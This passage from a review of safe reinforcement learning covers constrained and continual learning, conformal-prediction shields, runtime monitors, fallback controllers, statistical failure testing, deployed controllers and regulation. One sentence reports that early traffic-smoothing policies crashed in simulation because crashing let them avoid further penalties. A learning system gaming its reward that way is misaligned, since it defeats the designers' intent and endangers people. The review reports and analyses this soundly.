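| CPPO-PID (a smoother Lagrangian method) | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Replay of old experience | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | Out of memory | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |

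No method did well on all three measures in both tasks. CPO learned the arm tasks at a lower cost than PPO but forgot the most on the cheetah. Safe EWC had the best combination of cost and forgetting on the cheetah but completed few of the arm tasks. It also had the lowest cost on the ant, where most methods were still improving near the end and so had little to forget.

The experiments don't show how much EWC contributed to these results, because no run combined the cost penalty with ordinary PPO. EWC alone left the cheetah's forgetting unchanged and reduced its cost by only 13%, so the penalty probably accounts for most of Safe EWC's safety advantage. The arm's costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its mean.

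CPO's cost on the arm jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and jumped again when the button task returned. The rule about the mug was the same throughout, so the policy had not learned it in a way that carried over to a new task. The agent in these experiments also knew when each task began, whereas tyres wear down without any such signal. The constraints were soft, meaning that some violations were permitted.

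*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* includes adaptation time in the safety test, as Tomashevskiy had called for. The method predicts the next change in conditions and estimates whether the policy can adapt within a set time. If not, the system tightens its constraints or relies on a shield. This reduced violations early in adaptation, with smaller differences later. The experiments did not fully measure the effect on task performance.

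### A margin that follows forecast errors

A shield can adapt faster than a policy because it may need to change only its safety margin. *Conformal prediction* sets this margin from past forecast errors. With 99 past errors and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it if new errors follow the same pattern as old ones. Tyre wear changes that pattern, so the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

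*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, widens the margin after each miss and narrows it otherwise. It replaces the fixed 5% with an adjustable number α_t, which it updates by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(0.05 − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of past errors, so a smaller α_t means a wider margin. With a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095 and a correct forecast raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 correct forecasts to cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 5% even if conditions change.

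That average does not control when the misses occur. Over 10,000 steps, 95% coverage allows 500 misses, and they could all come in a row just after conditions change. For a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, that would be 25 seconds of bad forecasts.

The update rule usually ends such a run much sooner. If α_t starts at 0.05, six consecutive misses bring it below zero, and the margin then covers every possible outcome. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 60 centimetres during those six misses. With γ = 0.0001, ending the run would take 527 misses. A calm period can also make the shield slower to react. If unusually good forecasts have let α_t rise to 0.5, ending the run takes 53 misses at the original step size, and the robot travels more than 5 metres in that time.

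Kwon and colleagues adapt both the forecast and the margin for robots with hidden changes in friction or mass. Their forecasting model adjusts to the robot's recent movements, just as the glucose shield's model adjusts to a patient's recent readings. Their shield forecasts the results of several actions the policy might take and removes any action whose forecast result falls inside the conformal margin around a hazard.

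Ordinary adaptive conformal prediction treats a near miss and a serious accident alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for severity by replacing the error term e_t with e_t(1 + βc_t), where c_t is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With a target miss rate α, the long-run violation rate is at most α and the average severity per step is at most α/β. For α = 0.05 and β = 10, the severity bound is 0.005, which still permits one violation of maximum severity every 200 steps on average.

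In an excerpt from one simulation, the new method recovered from a change in dynamics after one violation, compared with ten for the standard method. On MountainCar, with a 10% target for both, the new method violated the constraint in 1.5% of steps and the standard method in 6.0%. But with a 1% target, the standard method violated the constraint in 0.9% of steps, with a lower average severity and a slightly better task score than the new method at 10%. Much of the new method's advantage on this task may therefore come from stricter behaviour at the same nominal target.

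The guarantee also depends on the shield always having at least one action it can approve. When the margin covers every outcome, the shield may block all ordinary actions. Wu and colleagues assume that a permitted action always exists and suggest using a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, to provide one.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the policy is outside its training conditions and, if it finds them, hands control to a fallback controller. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The faults in the main comparison were noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck actuator. The best detector learned how the state normally changes after each action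 and flagged changes that did not fit.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps, that detector flagged 12.8% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, only about one flagged step in 136 would actually be faulty. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would miss more faults or detect them later.

Including the robot's actions shortened the detection delay by six steps compared with a version that used only its states. Averaging the score over 20 steps made the detector more accurate, though it also delays the alarm. Gradual drift is particularly hard to detect early because the first abnormal movements look almost normal. The main comparison excluded gradual drift because the researchers could not set suitable levels of it in three of the six environments, so the figures above apply to sudden faults rather than slow wear.

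Some earlier evaluations overstated detectors' performance. A detector's score can rise during a run even without a fault, so comparing scores before and after a fault can credit the detector for that rise. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty run with a normal run at the same time step, one detector's result fell from 0.90 to 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

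A monitor can also check an assumption behind a safety proof. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a learned certificate's condition still holds as the system runs. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any false alarm during an episode stays below a chosen limit. This limit does not guarantee that the monitor will detect an invalid certificate in time.

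### When the fallback is unsafe too

Handing over control works best when a reliable alternative exists. In a simulated power network, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) switched from a learned policy to a conventional optimiser when uncertainty was high. The optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out test episodes and removed 94.0% of the gap in constraint cost in critical states. A looser setting handed over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the gap. The safety gains therefore came with frequent use of the optimiser that the learned policy was meant to replace.

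For robots that can fall, the fallback policy may be much less reliable. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a fallback balancing policy could bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a stable stand within three seconds. The monitor switches control to the balancing policy when recovery looks doubtful or the state is unfamiliar.

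In simulation, under the hardest pushes, the monitor predicted every fall, but the robot still fell in 8.94% of trials, compared with 12.21% without the monitor. The balancing policy could not always save the robot after taking over, so better warnings alone would not have prevented the remaining falls. Feng and colleagues attribute these falls mainly to the large random variations in their simulator and expect fewer on a real robot, but they did not measure a failure rate in their hardware tests.

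*RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for vision-language-action models, also argues that an alarm is useful only while an intervention can still work. Whether a robot can recover depends on its current state, its fallback controller and the time left.

Changing conditions can also make the fallback fail. The braking robot's shield intervenes 2 metres from an obstacle because the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If wear halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres, so it hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second even though the shield intervened as designed. If the policy and its fallback share a camera, a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

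In other systems, stopping is dangerous. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without insulin for long. If no available action leads to safety, the controller can only try to limit the harm. In the humanoid tests, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. Feng and colleagues suggest this might be enough time to respond in a way that reduces the damage.

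## How much evidence is enough to deploy a learned policy?

Even if a policy satisfies its cost limit and has a shield, a monitor and a fallback controller, someone still has to decide whether the whole system fails rarely enough to deploy. Statistical testing informs this decision by counting failures over many runs. It doesn't require equations of motion, access to the network's weights or a formal solver.

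### Counting failures

If a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. For large n, this rules out failure rates above about 3/n.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
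| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million runs to show a failure rate of at most one in a million. If each run takes a minute, three million runs keep one physical robot busy for almost six years. Tomilin and colleagues reached a million simulated steps per second on two tasks. At that speed, three million runs of 1,000 steps take 50 minutes. The number of runs is therefore a serious obstacle mainly on hardware, while in simulation the harder problem is knowing whether the simulator is accurate.

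Whether one failure in a million runs is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often the policy runs. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 runs a day would have a failure about every ten days. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in large aircraft to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for more than 340 years without such a failure.

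The formula also holds only if the policy stays the same. If an engineer retrains it, the old runs are evidence about a different policy, so the count starts again.

### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of runs, and the robot never fails on a dry floor. To show an overall failure rate of at most one in a million, the tester only has to show a rate of at most one in 10,000 on wet floors. That takes 30,000 runs without a failure instead of three million.

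This saving requires the tester to have some other reason, such as a proof, to believe that dry floors are safe, and to know how often the floor is wet. If the robot moves to a building where the floor is wet on 20% of runs, the same 30,000 clean runs support only the weaker claim that the overall failure rate is at most 20 in a million.

*Importance sampling* is a more general version that doesn't assume that dry floors are safe. The tester might make the floor wet on half of the test runs and correct for this by weighting the failures. A failure on a wet floor counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and one on a dry floor counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 failures.

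Another method, *splitting*, divides the path to an accident into a series of near misses and estimates the probability of each stage separately. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of a stairwell on one run in 100. From there, it comes within 30 centimetres one time in 100, and from there it goes over the edge one time in 100. The overall probability of a fall is then one in a million. The tester can save the simulator's state at each stage and restart from it many times. About 10,000 runs per stage estimate each stage's probability to within roughly 10%, and the overall probability to within roughly 17%. Direct testing would need about 33 million runs for the same precision. Splitting can miss accidents that skip the chosen stages, such as a sudden motor fault that throws the robot down the stairs from two metres away.

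Programs can also search for failures without estimating how common they are. This is useful for debugging, but a policy that fails in 50 of 1,000 scenarios chosen to be hard does not have a 5% failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, the tester would have to know how often such scenarios occur.

Prashant and Easwaran use generated scenarios to improve a policy and then evaluate it again. They train a policy with PPO, sample 1,000 runs, and draw a strict and a lenient boundary around the states that seem safe. Safety is in doubt between the two boundaries, and they find states there with the help of a neural network that compresses images of the states into a few numbers. They then continue training from starting points likely to lead to those states.

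The table gives a range for the probability of a safety violation, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. Adversarial training, the closest competitor, deliberately disturbs the policy.

| Task | After first training | Then generated scenarios | Then more PPO | Then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% | 9–24% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% | 10–19% |

Training on generated scenarios narrowed the range more than the same amount of ordinary training did. But the lower ends of the ranges imply that even the improved policies break their constraints on at least 9% of runs, which is evidence against deploying them. If all 1,000 runs had finished without a violation, simple counting would have given an upper bound of 0.7% on the violation rate at the same confidence. The experiments were all run in simulation.

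### From a simulated test to a real robot

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds a statistical test into the training loop. The policies learn through an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that score well. The test then runs the policy from random starting states with random disturbances. The policy passes if the runs establish with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of such scenarios, which takes about 459 runs without a failure. If it fails any run, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set and later restarts the test from zero. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. If no policy passes in the larger region, the program returns to the last policy that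 passed.

The first region comes from a Lyapunov function for a simplified linear model. The final regions were 6.14 times as large for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. Since the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, both increases correspond to a region about 57% wider in each direction, on average. The larger regions have a weaker, statistical guarantee, whereas the original ones had a proof for the linear model.

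Four versions of soft actor-critic failed the test on both systems. Their violation rates in the original quadrotor region ranged from 5% to 48%. The Lagrangian version had the highest rate there and the lowest on the cart-pole, where it still failed at 2.6%. But the new method trained its quadrotor policy for about 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, while the other algorithms had about 10 hours on one core, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing during training.

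On hardware, Curcio and colleagues compared their policies only with the linear controller. Their policies balanced the pole and flew the quadrotor between waypoints, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. The linear controller failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on. They measured tracking error and completion time in these tests but gave no failure rate. The 99% confidence applies only to the simulated scenarios.

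Another result shows that that confidence can mean little outside the tested conditions. The two quadrotor policies from the first stage of training had passed the test in their smaller region, but neither could complete the course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Either the course took them outside the region or the physics differed too much. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region is a good indicator of readiness for deployment, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from only two machines.

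Repeated testing can also let a bad policy through. A policy that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios still has almost a 1% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. Dejavu, described in the section on simulation, avoids this by dividing a fixed error probability among all its tests.

### What controllers in actual use rely on

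Developers of three controllers that have run outside the laboratory have published their safeguards in detail. All three controllers relied mainly on hard engineering limits for safety.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller from DeepMind and Google that ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. It alternated with a conventional rule-based controller, usually day by day, for three months at each site, and used 9% and 13% less energy. Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible settings, all of which obeyed 59 fixed limits on its actions. Neural networks then predicted 24 further quantities, such as temperatures, that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded any setting for which

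μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the average prediction of several networks, σ is how much they disagree, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 7°C, a prediction of 6.5°C, a disagreement of 0.3 and α = 2, the total is 7.1 and the controller rejects the setting.

Luo and colleagues considered assigning penalties to violations, as Lagrangian methods do, but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. They also retrained the networks every day, so no policy stayed fixed long enough to test extensively. The system sometimes violated the limits it enforced by prediction, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The building's own management system checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

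*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count the better-known cooling of Google's data centres as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which suggests that Google used reinforcement learning there but gives few details of that system.

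The second controller sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* that it went live in March 2024 and made 34 million decisions in six months. One shared policy, trained in simulation with eight agents, controls 67 sets of signs. Its reward includes a safety term, but its creators did not rely on it to enforce the rules. A mask blocks any limit that would make drivers slow by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Other rules keep limits close to the traffic speed, cap them at the legal maximum and remove isolated jumps. Software at the traffic centre checks the result before posting it.

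Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the policy acts without correction up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a lower speed limit, which the policy did not learn about in training.

| Decisions that needed no correction after masking | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 81% | 87% |
| Without signs that have a lower maximum | 98% | 98% |
| Without those signs, peak hours only | 93% | 87% |

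The rules intervened more often at peak hours, when a bad speed limit affects the most drivers. A decision still counts as uncorrected in these figures if the mask had already removed the policy's preferred choice.

The crash rate fell by 26% from the year before, but Zhang and colleagues call this preliminary, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The signs update every 30 seconds, so thousands of the 34 million decisions may belong to the same traffic jam, and the decisions can't be counted as independent tests. Before the launch, the policy ran for about two months on live data without controlling the signs. This trial can reveal illegal or strange outputs, but not how drivers would respond to them.

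The third controller adjusted cruise control in 100 cars on the same highway in November 2022, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain that early versions crashed in simulation because a crash let them avoid further penalties. They stopped crashing after the reward was changed to include the fuel consumption of the cars behind and the training horizon was lengthened. The version on the road could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's factory-fitted cruise control. It did not receive the distance to the car in front, so it relied on the factory system and a trained driver to prevent collisions. Additional code kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 miles per hour and close to the car's current speed.

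An earlier version controlled acceleration directly and needed its own emergency rule. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) made the car brake at its maximum permitted rate whenever a cautious estimate of the time to collision fell below six seconds. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rule enforces a gap of at least 30 metres.

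Many of the faults that Jang and colleagues found during the test week were outside the neural network. The speed setting defaulted to 59 miles per hour when a car was at a full stop, some cars misjudged their direction of travel, and a server that supplied target speeds went offline for about ten minutes. Proving properties of the network would not have revealed any of these faults. The team found several of the faults by testing each new version on five to ten cars before deploying it to the whole fleet.

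None of the three controllers depended on a constrained training algorithm to stay within its safety limits. The cooling system came closest, but it applied its learned constraints when choosing actions and had independent checks as a backup. Three published cases are a small sample, and developers who rely on weaker safeguards may be less likely to publish.

### Do deployment standards exist?

Gu and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning lacks technical and legal standards for industrial deployment. That claim is now too broad for road vehicles, though it is close to true for aviation, and it will soon become less true in European law.

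| Document | What it requires | Policies that learned by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (2024) | Defined operating conditions, representative data, evidence that the model generalises | Outside its scope |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | A controlled process for developing machine learning for aviation | Outside the scope of the first version |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A safety argument for AI in road vehicles, from requirements to monitoring in use | Possible, but developers must adapt the data requirements |
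| UL 4600 (2020, revised 2023) | A complete safety case for an autonomous product, with independent assessment | Possible, with no special test |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight and robustness for high-risk uses | Covered if the use is high-risk |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its current guidance to supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving reinforcement learning for later. Its November 2025 proposal for more formal guidance kept the same limit. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted their joint document only for supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. A developer of a reinforcement-learning autopilot would therefore have to agree on a method of approval with the regulator case by case.

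One reason for the exclusion is that these documents rely heavily on the developer showing that the training data represent the operating conditions. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own training data, which change as it learns. The developer would instead have to justify the simulator, the reward and the cost function.

The two road-vehicle documents are more flexible because they require an argument supported by evidence. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety. A developer could combine a proof about a shield, simulated failure rates and road tests, and would have to explain why together they are enough. UL 4600 was already available when Gu and colleagues first published their review. ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer, publicly available specification, a type of document that requires less consensus than a full international standard.

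The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including safety components in road traffic and energy supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The 2027 date would probably apply to the Nashville speed-limit controller if a European road authority used it. Cars and aircraft mostly follow their own sector's rules. The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to control harmful feedback loops, and they may need a new assessment if a system changes in ways they did not plan for at the first one.

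Gu and colleagues also asked who is responsible when somebody is injured. Part of the answer in Europe is a 2024 product liability directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in products sold after December 9, 2026. The directive does not define what makes a learned policy defective.

The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, but it does not set the thresholds. A provider that chooses a threshold of one failure in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that its system meets it, while a provider that chooses one in a million needs about three million.
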